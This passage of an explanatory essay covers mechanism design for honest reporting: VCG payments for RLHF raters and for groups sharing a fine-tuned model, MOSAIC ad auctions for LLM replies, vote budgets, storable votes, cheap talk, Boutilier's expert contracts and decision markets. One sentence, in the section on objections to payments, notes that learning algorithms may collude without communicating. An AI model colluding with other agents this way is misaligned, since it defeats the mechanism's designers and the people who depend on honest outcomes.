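Ordinary RLHF can run into the same problem without any formal weighting, because a rater's weight is his share of the labels. If raters choose how many comparisons to make, those with the strongest views can gain more weight by doing more. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues, A may choose gentle answers to avoid being dropped. The developer can deal with the first problem by giving every rater the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. For the second, it could check raters' work only on questions with a known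 answer, such as whether a response misstates the dose of a drug.

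## Making influence cost something: payments and limited budgets

Strategyproof voting rules ignore how strongly people feel, so a rater with a lot at stake can lose to nine who barely care. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues point out that ordinary reward modelling favours responses most raters find acceptable over distinctive ones that some raters strongly support. A system can account for strength of feeling and still get honest reports if raters have to give up money or part of a limited supply of votes for the influence they use.

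### Paying for the harm to others

Suppose A, B and C must choose between two policies. Policy X is worth $5 more than policy Y to A and $2 less to each of B and C. X is better by $1 overall, so the system chooses it. Without A, the system would have chosen Y, and B and C would have been $4 better off in total. A therefore pays $4, which leaves A $1 better off than under Y.

Now suppose X is worth only $3 more to A. If he says so, the system chooses Y. If he claims $5, he gets X, pays $4 and loses $1 overall. Claiming $50 would have the same result, because the price depends only on what B and C report. A's own report determines whether he buys X at that price, and he should want to only if X is worth over $4 more to him than Y.

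Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each participant pays

payment = others' best total without him − others' total under the chosen outcome.

After this payment, he is left with his own value plus the values the others report, minus an amount he can't affect. He therefore wants the system to maximise that sum, and reporting honestly lets it do so.

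The same payment can make a mean truthful. If each rater's loss is the squared distance between the result and his ideal point, the mean of the ideal points gives the smallest total loss. Suppose a squared distance of 1 would cost each rater $18. In the medical example, with B and C honestly reporting 0.2 and 0.1, A has these choices:

| A's report | Mean | A's loss | A's payment | Total cost to A |
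|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.300 | $1.62 | $0.81 | $2.43 |
| 1 | 0.433 | $0.50 | $2.89 | $3.39 |

Exaggerating brings the mean closer to what A wants, which saves him $1.12, but it raises his payment by $2.08.

### Charging groups that share a model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a platform that trains one language model for several groups. The groups might be departments of a company, or hospitals in the same city, that want slightly different things but can't each afford their own model.

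Each group reports its number of members and a reward model, which gives every possible response a score of zero or more. The platform scales the scores so that no group can gain influence just by multiplying them all. It then looks for the model that maximises

(each group's size × its average score for the model's responses, added up) − a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group likes some responses more than others and gives all of them a positive score, it can always gain by understating the score of its least favourite.

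Their payment is the VCG payment, except that the penalty counts as part of the others' total. A group therefore pays for pulling the model away from its original behaviour as well as for the harm it does to other groups.

For example, suppose two groups of one member each share a model that has two possible answers to a question and at first gives each half the time. Group 1 scores the cautious answer 1 and the brief one 0.5. Group 2 scores the brief answer 1 and the cautious one 0. With a standard penalty of strength 1, Group 1 faces this choice:

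| Group 1's reported score for the brief answer | Share of cautious answers | True value to Group 1 | Payment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 38% | 0.689 | 0.028 | 0.661 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.630 |

For common penalties, Sun and colleagues prove that any payment that makes honesty optimal whatever the others report can differ from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If such a payment is never negative, it is at least as high as theirs. Honesty remains approximately optimal when measurements are noisy. If the scores used in training are off by at most ε, a group of *w* members can gain no more than 2*w*ε by lying.

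Computing the payments is expensive, because the platform has to know what model it would have trained without each group. Ten groups would require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The platform can choose among versions of the model saved partway through the main training run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed.
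- It can do a short training run without each group. This preserves the guarantee, but the final model may suit the other groups better than the short run's model does, in which case the platform has to pay the group.

The researchers tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the other task, the model summarised Reddit posts, and one group cared about faithfulness while the other cared about overall quality. The two groups had ten members in total, split 3–7, 5–5 or 7–3. To avoid repeated training, the researchers trained one model for each goal, blended the two in different proportions and picked the best blend.

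In the tests, a simulated group could lie by overstating its size or by skewing its scores against whatever the other group liked. Both lies produced a model that the lying group liked better, but its higher payments outweighed the gain in every case. The tests show that the payments work as intended on a real model's outputs. Because the groups were simulated, the tests don't show whether people would understand the prices and report honestly.

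An annotator supplies only comparisons, not a whole reward model as a hospital might. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, show how to compute payments from comparisons. A planner asks each participant to choose one option from each of several pairs, uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the participant's costs from these answers alone, and then calculates the outcome and the payments. The most a participant can gain by lying falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of comparisons, so halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. They tested the method in a simulated electricity market, where households accept changes in when they use power, but not on a language model.

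### Advertisers who want to change a reply

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes a way to charge for influence over a single reply instead of a whole model. Advertisers want a chatbot to mention their products, while the platform wants the reply to stay close to what its ordinary model would generate.

The VCG rule is hard to use here because its guarantee requires the system to find the best outcome exactly, and no system can search every possible reply. If it settles for a merely good one, an advertiser may be able to gain by lying. Soumalias and colleagues' mechanism, MOSAIC, avoids this problem in four steps:

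1. A language model writes a set of candidate replies, after receiving short factual descriptions of the advertisers.
2. Each advertiser reports a score for every candidate.
3. The system draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high total scores and those that the ordinary model would be likely to write.
4. It charges each advertiser according to a formula that fits this way of drawing replies.

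Honesty is optimal for advertisers however few candidate replies there are. Each advertiser's expected gain equals the amount she adds to the platform's objective over those candidates, which is what she would gain under the VCG rule if they were the only possible replies. An advertiser who doesn't care which candidate wins therefore gains nothing. Otherwise, advertisers with nothing relevant to sell could profit by joining, and might drive out the relevant ones.

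An advertiser who stays out of this auction may see the chatbot recommend a rival, whereas staying out of most auctions leaves a person no worse off. Soumalias and colleagues show that their mechanism can't guarantee that everyone gains by taking part, although an advertiser who likes or is indifferent to every candidate never expects to lose. Rater A is in a similar position, since the finished model affects him whether or not he helps to train it.

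The experiments tested MOSAIC on 50 questions, 25 times each, with two invented advertisers per question. With 20 candidate replies, the final replies came close to the estimated optimum, and the process converged using about as much computation as five ordinary replies.

Later work has focused on advertising. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a separate auction for each segment of a reply. Ordinary content, such as a Wikipedia page, also competes, so a segment need not contain an advertisement. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to find a good reply with fewer resources when each evaluation requires many.

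### Objections to payments

Paid annotators expect to receive money, so instead of billing them, a company could pay each one a fixed fee and deduct the charge. With a fee of $10, A would keep $6 in the first example. Sun and colleagues' result allows this because the fee doesn't depend on what A reports.

But the company can't pass A's $4 on to B and C. If they received it, B could raise A's payment to $4.50 by claiming that X would cost him $2.50 instead of $2. As Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, classic theorems show that when nobody can be excluded from the result, no strategyproof rule can always choose the best outcome and pay out exactly what it collects. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) cites a mechanism by Athey and Segal that balances its budget but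 meets only a weaker standard of truthfulness, under which honesty is best for someone who expects the others to be honest.

Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose X is worth $5 to A and would cost B and C $2 each, but B and C each claim it would cost them $6. The system chooses Y, and neither B nor C pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough to defeat A. B takes a risk, since if C honestly reports $2, B must pay $3 for a result worth only $2 to him. But C pays nothing either way, so he has no reason to betray B. One person with two accounts could use the same trick without trusting anyone. When preferences are single-peaked, such groups gain nothing by colluding under the median. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) adds that when the participants are learning algorithms, they may come to collude without communicating.

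Charging for each round separately also works only if the rounds don't affect each other. If next week's training starts from this week's model, A's report may affect later decisions, and he pays nothing for that effect. The dynamic pivot mechanism, which *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* lists among the main advances since 2006, also charges each participant for their effect on others in later rounds. To calculate that charge, the designer needs a reliable model of how people's preferences will change. Landolt and colleagues' version for repeated rounds instead alternates between learning people's preferences and acting on them. Its guarantees become exact only in the long run, and the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows about eightfold.

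Payments also favour the rich. If A can easily spend $500 to get X, while B and C care just as much about avoiding X but can afford only $100 each, the system chooses X and A pays $200. This matters less when the payers are departments whose budgets the company sets. For individual raters, the company could replace dollars with points and give everyone the same number. But raters lose nothing by spending points that have no other use, so points discourage exaggeration only if raters have a limited supply and will want some for later decisions.

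### A fixed number of strong preferences

A rater who can report a strong preference without giving anything up has an incentive to report one for every comparison. If he must mark exactly five out of ten comparisons as strong preferences, he has to choose which five. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove that such a budget can make people almost completely honest.

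In their voting example, two people make a series of choices between two options. Each person values getting his way at 2 when he feels strongly and 1 when he doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The system picks the option with the larger total of reported strengths and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

Suppose A knows only that B is as likely to agree with him as to disagree, and as likely to feel strongly as weakly. A then gets his way seven times in eight if he marks a comparison as strong and five times in eight if he marks it as weak. A strong mark therefore raises his chance by a quarter. That is worth 0.5 to him if he really does feel strongly and 0.25 if he doesn't, so he puts his five marks where he cares most. If both do this and the budget fits their preferences, each gets about 1.19 per comparison on average, compared with 1.125 under a simple vote with ties decided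 by a coin. (The full mechanism also fixes how often each person may favour each side.)

The budget sometimes forces people to lie. If A feels strongly about seven of the ten comparisons, he has to mark two of those as weak. The expected share of such false marks is about 12 percent with ten comparisons, 4 percent with 100, and 1.3 percent with 1,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, in general, this share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions.

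As that number grows, anyone who reports as honestly as the budget allows gets close to the intended average payoff, whatever the others do. Groups can't gain much by colluding either, but with three or more people, the system has to check each group's joint reports and replace them with random ones if they depart too far from the expected pattern.

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct one detail of the original theorem. When there are more than two kinds of preference, one forced lie can lead to another. Suppose a rater must use the labels "strong", "mild" and "indifferent" once each, but his real preferences are strong, strong and mild. He could tell only one lie, by marking a strong preference as indifferent. If that would hurt him too much, he may prefer to tell two, marking the strong preference as mild and the mild one as indifferent.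 The share of false reports still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. The problem doesn't arise when the only labels are strong and weak.

To set the budget, the designer has to know how often people feel strongly. If A feels strongly about eight comparisons in ten but the budget lets him mark only five as strong, he must mark the other three falsely. Making more comparisons doesn't reduce that proportion.

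A must also be unable to guess B's view of a particular comparison. A strong mark is wasted if A knows that B agrees with him, because they will get their way anyway, but it raises his chance of winning by half if he knows that B disagrees. He may then mark a weak preference as strong where B opposes him, and a strong one as weak where B agrees.

### Saving votes for later

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes a simpler kind of budget for committees that meet regularly, such as the Governing Council of the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and may use it immediately or save it. A member who saves his first vote can cast two at the next meeting.

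Suppose there are two members and two meetings. Casting a vote at the first meeting raises a member's chance of getting his way there by 25 percentage points, whatever the other member does, and saving it raises his chance at the second meeting by the same amount. He should vote now if he cares about the present decision more than he expects to care about the next one. If the strength of his preference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, he should vote when it is above 0.5. Each member's gain over deciding everything by coin toss is then 12.5 percent larger with storable votes than with ordinary voting.

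A member who chooses the wrong cut-off still gains if he values both meetings equally and saves his vote at least sometimes. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that people in the laboratory didn't follow the theoretically best strategy, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and the results were almost as good as the theory predicts.

Storable votes can also help a permanent minority. If A disagrees with B and C on every question, he always loses an ordinary majority vote. But if he saves his votes from the first two meetings while B and C use theirs at each meeting, he can win the third by three votes to two. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005), by Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, concludes that such a scheme can give minorities more power without making the group as a whole worse off.

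Casella found examples with more than two voters in which storable votes do worse than ordinary ones. Her analysis suggests that storable votes should usually do better if the committee is large enough, meets often enough or has members who are not too polarised.

### Artificial currencies

A designer can also give people credits and let them bid. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* shows how to convert any payment rule for a single decision into a credit-based rule for repeated decisions, so that the gain from lying vanishes over time. According to *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), this method requires the designer to estimate how much each person would spend if the auctions used real money, which means knowing people's private preferences in advance. The "karma" schemes studied in that paper let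 people earn credits by giving way to others.

Other methods need less information. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer show in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* that a participant can secure half of her "ideal utility" without knowing anyone else's preferences or strategy. Her ideal utility is what she would get from her fair share of the rounds if she could choose the ones she valued most.

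*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes a simple argument for this guarantee, using a minimum price of two credits a round. Suppose three researchers share a telescope for 300 nights and receive 100 credits each. Two together have 200 credits, so they can keep the third away on at most 100 nights. She has enough credits for 50 nights, half of her fair share, and she can bid on the ones that matter most to her. Later researchers have raised the guarantee above 60 percent.

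In these schemes, one person wins each round, but raters A, B and C all have to share the same model. Their situation is closer to the one Onyeze and colleagues study, in which several research groups may want the same telescope data. A group that expects the others to bid for the data has a reason to understate its own interest and let them spend their credits. The mechanism discourages this by excluding groups that don't contribute enough. If participants follow the proposed bidding strategy, the outcome is close to one where no subset of them could all do better by pooling their credits and choosing for themselves, although the approximation worsens as the number of participants grows.

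A company could not exclude raters from a model that everyone uses. The raters' preferences also differ from a research group's, because unwanted data is merely useless to the group, while raters B and C dislike answers with fewer caveats.

### Budgets in training feedback

Nobody appears to have applied linking, storable votes or artificial currencies to the feedback that trains language models, although universities have used artificial currencies on a large scale to allocate course places. Payments have received more attention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* covers VCG-style training, and Landolt and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Duan that uses second-price auctions to collect feedback.

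The budget schemes rest on different assumptions about people's preferences:

| Scheme | Independence | Who must know how often people feel strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Linking decisions | Between rounds and between people | The designer |
| Storable votes | Between rounds and between people | The voters, to decide when to save |
| Credits, one winner per round | Between rounds | Each participant, for her own preferences |
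| Credits, shared goods | Between rounds only | Each participant, to pace her spending |

Linking would be the easiest to try. Many raters already mark their preferences on a short scale, so a company could limit how often each rater may use the ends of the scale. It might estimate the right limit from earlier ratings, but if raters were already exaggerating, the estimate would be too high.

Independence would be harder to achieve in RLHF. Each comparison in Jackson and Sonnenschein's model settles a separate decision, whereas all ten comparisons in RLHF train the same language model, so a strong mark on one affects its answers to many other questions. If A wants blunter answers everywhere, he would put his five strong marks on the pairs that differ most in bluntness, even if he hardly cares about those questions. The limit would stop him from marking all ten as strong, but his marks still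 would not reliably show how much he cares about each comparison.

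## Experts who know the facts and have a stake in the decision

The division head who wants her product approved also knows better than the chief strategy officer how likely demand is to be high. A median or a fixed supply of votes can help a company combine what several people want, but neither lets the officer learn that probability when the only person who knows it wants him to believe it is above his threshold.

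### What a biased adviser can say for free

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for advice that the adviser loses nothing by giving and that nobody can check. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a client can learn from such advice when he knows which way the adviser is biased. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser who always wants lower interest rates than the central bank does. He won't admit this, and will say instead that inflation isn't a problem.

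In the standard numerical example, the best decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a company asks a medical consultant how often its model should answer without caveats. He knows from clinical data which rate is best for the company, but he wants the rate to be 0.1 higher. If the company believed every figure he gave, he would add 0.1 to each one, and the company would soon stop believing him.

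The company can still believe the expert if he says only whether the best rate is below or above 0.3. It then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. When the best rate is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two choices, so he doesn't mind which the company makes. He prefers 0.15 when the best rate is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so he never gains by lying.

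The same reasoning limits how much detail he can give. At every cut-off, the rate he wants must lie halfway between the two neighbouring choices, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times his bias. With a bias of 0.1, the ranges are 0.3 and 0.7 long. With three ranges, the second would have to be at least 0.4 long and the third at least 0.8, which add up to more than the scale's length of 1.

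| Consultant's bias | Most ranges he can distinguish | Cut-offs | Company's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

In the last row the company learns nothing and always chooses 0.5. This can happen at any level of bias, because if the company ignores the consultant, he has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to agree on one before the consultant saw the data.

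The consultant loses from this too. With a bias of 0.1, his average squared distance from what he wants is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if he could commit to being honest. The company would also do better to let him set the rate. He would set it 0.1 too high every time, for a squared error of 0.01 instead of an average of 0.031.

A less reliable channel can help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, suppose that one message in 126 gets lost and a random one arrives in its place. They construct an equilibrium in which the consultant reports which of three ranges contains the best rate, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and nearly every stray message looks like the lowest report. Because that report might be a stray, the company responds to it by choosing 0.1 instead of 0.02. When the best rate is very low, 0.1 is closer to what the consultant wants, so he is willing to report that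 the rate is in the lowest range. The company's average squared error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, including the errors caused by lost messages.

The gain is small, and a company would struggle to arrange exactly the right amount of noise. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists longer conversations, more experts and contracts with the expert as more practical remedies.

### Compensating the division head

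Boutilier's contract compensates the division head for giving up the decision she could have obtained by lying. In a simpler version of her stake, approval is worth $10,000 to her however well the product sells, and rejection is worth nothing. The officer approves if the division head reports a probability of high demand above 0.5. She believes the probability is 0.3, so without a contract she would report 0.6 and gain $10,000.

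The basic rule is

payment = value to her of her favourite decision − value to her of the decision taken.

If the expert reports 0.3, the officer rejects the product and pays her 10. If she reports 0.6, he approves it and pays her nothing, but she gains 10 from the approval. She ends up with 10 either way, so she loses nothing by reporting honestly.

It doesn't earn her anything either. To give her a positive reason to be honest, the officer can add a bonus for accuracy, such as 1 minus her quadratic loss:

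| Report | Decision | Value of decision | Compensation | Expected bonus | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | Reject | 0 | 10 | 0.79 | 10.79 |
| 0.6 | Approve | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 10.70 |

The bonus would not work without the compensation. If her belief is 0.3, she can get approval by raising her report by slightly more than 0.2, which increases her expected loss by about 0.04. The officer would have to multiply the bonus by 250 to make that lie cost her 10. At a belief of 0.49, he would have to multiply it by 100,000. However large the bonus, she would still lie at some beliefs just below the threshold.

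When the value of approval depends on demand, the compensation has to depend on it too. In the earlier version of the example, approval was worth 10 to the expert if demand was high and −2 if it was low. If she believes the probability of high demand is 0.4 and says so, the officer rejects the product. He later pays her 10 if demand turns out high, and she pays him 2 if it turns out low. Her expected payment is 2.8, the same as her expected value from approval. An expert who believed the probability was 0.1 wouldn't report 0.4 to get this deal, because she would expect to lose 0.8.

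Boutilier also identifies every rule that works. If the officer knows her stake, a payment makes honesty optimal exactly when it has the form

payment = proper score for her forecast − value to her of the decision taken.

Reporting honestly is the expert's only best choice if and only if the score is strictly proper. The subtraction matters most, because it removes whatever she would gain by changing the decision. Any proper score can be used, whether or not it is related to her stake.

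Each proper score comes from a convex, or bowl-shaped, curve *G*, whose height at each belief is what an honest expert with that belief expects to earn. The expert's score depends on the tangent to the curve at the probability she reports. The tangent's height at 1 is her score if demand is high, its height at 0 is her score if demand is low, and its height at her true belief is the score she expects. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so no report gives her a higher expected score than her true belief. For the accuracy bonus above, the curve's height at 0.3 is 0.79, while the tangent drawn at 0.6 has a height of only 0.70 there.

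### What the contract costs

The score can be any proper one, so the officer could drop the compensation for rejection, pay only the accuracy bonus and charge her 10 whenever he approves. She would still be honest, because she would expect a total of 0.79 from reporting 0.3 and 0.70 from reporting 0.6. But if she believed 0.7, she would pay 10 for an approval worth 10 and expect a bonus of 0.79. Given the choice, she would decline to make a forecast and hope that he approved anyway.

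Boutilier therefore considers two standards for voluntary participation. Under the weaker, an honest expert never expects to pay the officer more than he pays her. Under the stronger, she is at least as well off as she would be if he took her favourite decision, so she never gains by staying silent. The basic rule is the cheapest that meets the stronger standard. It can still be expensive, because the officer pays her the full 10 whenever she talks him out of a product she wanted.

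That may still be worthwhile if a bad product would lose the company far more. The rule costs nothing when she and the officer would always want the same decision given the same beliefs, and little when her stake is small. Boutilier suggests seeking forecasts from people in these positions, or from employees whose job requires them to forecast. He thinks many organisations meet these conditions, since employees' interests are usually fairly close to the company's and outside consultants seldom have much at stake in a particular decision.

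The officer doesn't have to reveal his threshold. He can announce how he will score her forecast and promise to deduct whatever his decision is worth to her. Without the deduction, keeping the threshold secret would make lying less attractive, since she couldn't be sure what report would win approval. But she would still exaggerate if she thought the threshold was probably just above her honest forecast.

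### When the officer can only estimate her stake

The deduction is exact only if the officer knows what approval is worth to her. Suppose he knows only that it is between 8 and 12, and uses 10. If the true value is 12, she gains 2 by exaggerating her forecast to win approval. If the true value is 8, she would rather report a low probability, lose the project and collect 10 in compensation, even when she believes the probability is 0.7.

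Boutilier proves that if the officer knows each value in the expert's stake to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the officer always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Here δ is 4, so the expert's gain of 2 is within the limit.

A larger accuracy bonus restricts how far she will go for that gain. Suppose the officer multiplies the bonus by 200. Moving her report by *d* then costs her 200*d*², so she won't move it by more than 0.1 to gain 2. She exaggerates only if her belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. (The officer can subtract a fixed amount of 150 from the bonus without changing her incentives, so that an honest forecast earns between 0 and 50 on average.)

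Mistakes in that range hurt the officer less than others would, because at a belief of 0.5 he is indifferent between approving the product and rejecting it. If the product would earn the company 100 with high demand and lose 100 with low demand, approving it wrongly costs an expected 20 at a belief of 0.4 but only 2 at 0.49. The bonus needs sharp penalties for errors only near the threshold, since a false report elsewhere doesn't change the decision. When the officer has several options, Boutilier recommends the sharpest penalties near the thresholds where a wrong choice would cost him most.

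The officer can't rely on her to say what approval is worth to her. If she said 20 and he believed her, she would receive 20 for a rejection that cost her 10. He has to estimate her stake from other evidence, such as how earlier approvals affected the budgets and careers of people in her position. Boutilier argues that managers usually have at least a rough idea of an expert's stake, and that a manager who ignores an expert's bias has no reason to trust her forecast anyway.

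### Experts with no stake who still distort the decision

Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event the expert forecasts, and that the officer eventually observes that event whatever he decides. These assumptions are reasonable for next year's oil price. But if the officer rejects a product, nobody will find out how many people would have bought it.

When only the chosen option gets tested, even an expert who doesn't care about the decision can have a reason to distort it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which people bet on what would happen under each possible action. A company then takes the action that looks best and cancels the bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that such markets do not reward honesty.

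Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. The market pays him for how much he improves the forecast for the chosen option:

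- If he is honest, solar falls to one third and the company chooses wind. He didn't improve the forecast for wind, so he earns nothing.
- If he corrects the forecast for solar but claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar. He then expects to earn 2/9 for his correction.

He has no stake in solar energy, so compensating him for one can't help. He would lie in the same way for any option on which he could show a large improvement.

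Chen, Kash and colleagues remove the problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by having the company choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance of selection, and the company divides the expert's score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose it picks the option that looks better 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. If the expert is honest, the company tests his solar forecast in only one case in ten but multiplies the score by ten, so his expected score for that forecast is still 2/9, or about 0.22. Calling wind hopeless no longer gains him anything, and it lowers his expected score for the wind forecast by 0.32.

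The same paper proves that every strictly truthful decision market needs this randomness. If an option had no chance of selection, an expert's forecast for it could never affect his pay, and he would have no reason to report it honestly. A company can make the random choices rare, but the payments then become very large. In the solar example, the expert wins or loses two thirds of a point for his correction before any scaling. If the company chose solar only one time in a hundred, he would win or owe about 67 points whenever it did. The company must also be willing to follow through on a choice it believes is worse, which is easier with two similar advertisements than with two power stations.

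Wang and Pfeiffer have since made these markets easier to run. Their *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows how people could trade ordinary contracts and expect the same payoffs as under the scoring rule. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), they simulate software agents that learn from such scores.

### Shares in the project

A company that refuses to choose at random can ask an expert for a recommendation and follow it. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay the expert. An expert paid for an accurate forecast of the recommended action will recommend whichever action is easiest to predict, even if it is a bad one. Suppose the best plan is equally likely to succeed or fail, while a bad plan is certain to fail. If the expert forecasts honestly, a common version of the quadratic score pays 0.5 on average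 for recommending the best plan and 1 for recommending the bad one.

They prove that the payment can give him a strict incentive to reveal only which action he thinks is best and how much value he expects it to produce. If a company also rewards him for truthfully reporting how risky the plan is, it gives him a reason to recommend the wrong plan.

Every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, suppose each share pays $1 per unit of value the project produces, and the company charges $1 for the first share, $2 for the second and so on. An expert who expects a value of 40 buys about 40 shares, which are worth $1,600 to him and cost about $800, so he makes about $800. If he recommended a plan worth 30, he would make about $450. He therefore recommends the better plan, and the company can infer the value he expects from the number of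 shares he buys.

If the company consults several experts, it must not let any of them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad plan. It also can't pay each expert according to how much he changed its mind, as a prediction market would. Under the rules Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, an expert can earn money even if his information is useless.

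Shares alone don't make the division head honest, because she cares about approval for its own sake. Suppose again that the product earns the company 100 if demand is high and loses 100 if it is low. With a quarter of the profits and losses, she would still want approval whenever she put the probability of high demand above 0.3. Even if she owned the whole project, she would want approval whenever she put the probability above 0.45.

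The two approaches work better together. If approval is worth a fixed 10 to the expert, the officer can pay her 10 for a rejection and give her 1 percent of the project. At a belief of 0.3, she expects 9.6 from approval and 10 from rejection. At 0.7, she expects 10.4 from approval and still 10 from rejection. She now wants approval exactly when the company should. The officer doesn't need to know how a rejected product would have sold, though he still has to know that approval is worth 10 to her.

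### Traders who profit from the forecast

A company could instead let many people bet on whether demand will be high and base its decision on the final forecast. In one common design, the market scoring rule, traders change the forecast one after another, and each earns the score of his own forecast minus the score of the one he replaced. Because these payments largely cancel, the company never pays more in total than it might have to pay a single expert.

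Suppose the market uses 100 times the quadratic loss, the forecast stands at 0.3 and the division head agrees with it. If she raises it to 0.51, she expects to lose 100 × 0.21², or about 4.4. That is worthwhile if she trades last, since approval brings her 10. But if someone else then moves the forecast back to 0.3, that trader expects to gain the 4.4, and she has lost her money without getting the product approved.

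Her attempt may even make the forecast more accurate than if she had stayed away. Boutilier describes a model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which this happens because manipulation gives other people a reason to take part. Suppose an engineer knows that the true probability is 0.2, but trading would take time and trouble that he values at 3. Correcting a forecast of 0.3 would earn him only 1, so he wouldn't bother. If she pushes the forecast up to 0.51, correcting it earns him 9.6, so he enters the market and moves it to the true probability.

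This requires the engineer to have the time and money to trade after she does, and to know that her figure is wrong. If the market closes first, her forecast stands. A trader with less information may also mistake her bet for a sign that she knows something. Boutilier also describes a model by Yiling Chen and three co-authors in which two people forecast a yes-or-no event in a two-stage game, and one of them benefits from a higher final forecast. The other has to judge how much of her forecast reflects what she knows and how much reflects what she wants, as a client does with a biased consultant. Unlike the consultant, she loses money by exaggerating.

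Neither model includes a way to make the manipulator honest or a measure of how much the manipulation harms the decision maker. Boutilier sketches how a company might add his compensation scheme to a market, but finds that the payments no longer cancel. If one trader replaces another's forecast, the company has to cover the value that the earlier trader would have got from the decision. If ten colleagues each gain 10 from approval and trade once each, the company could pay as much as 90 for the nine forecasts that later traders replace, and the bill grows with the number of traders.

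This arrangement always gives traders enough reason to take part if no trader has more at stake than the one before. Otherwise, a trader who likes the decision the current forecast would lead to may prefer to leave the forecast unchanged. Boutilier therefore suggests the company ask the people with the most at stake to forecast first.
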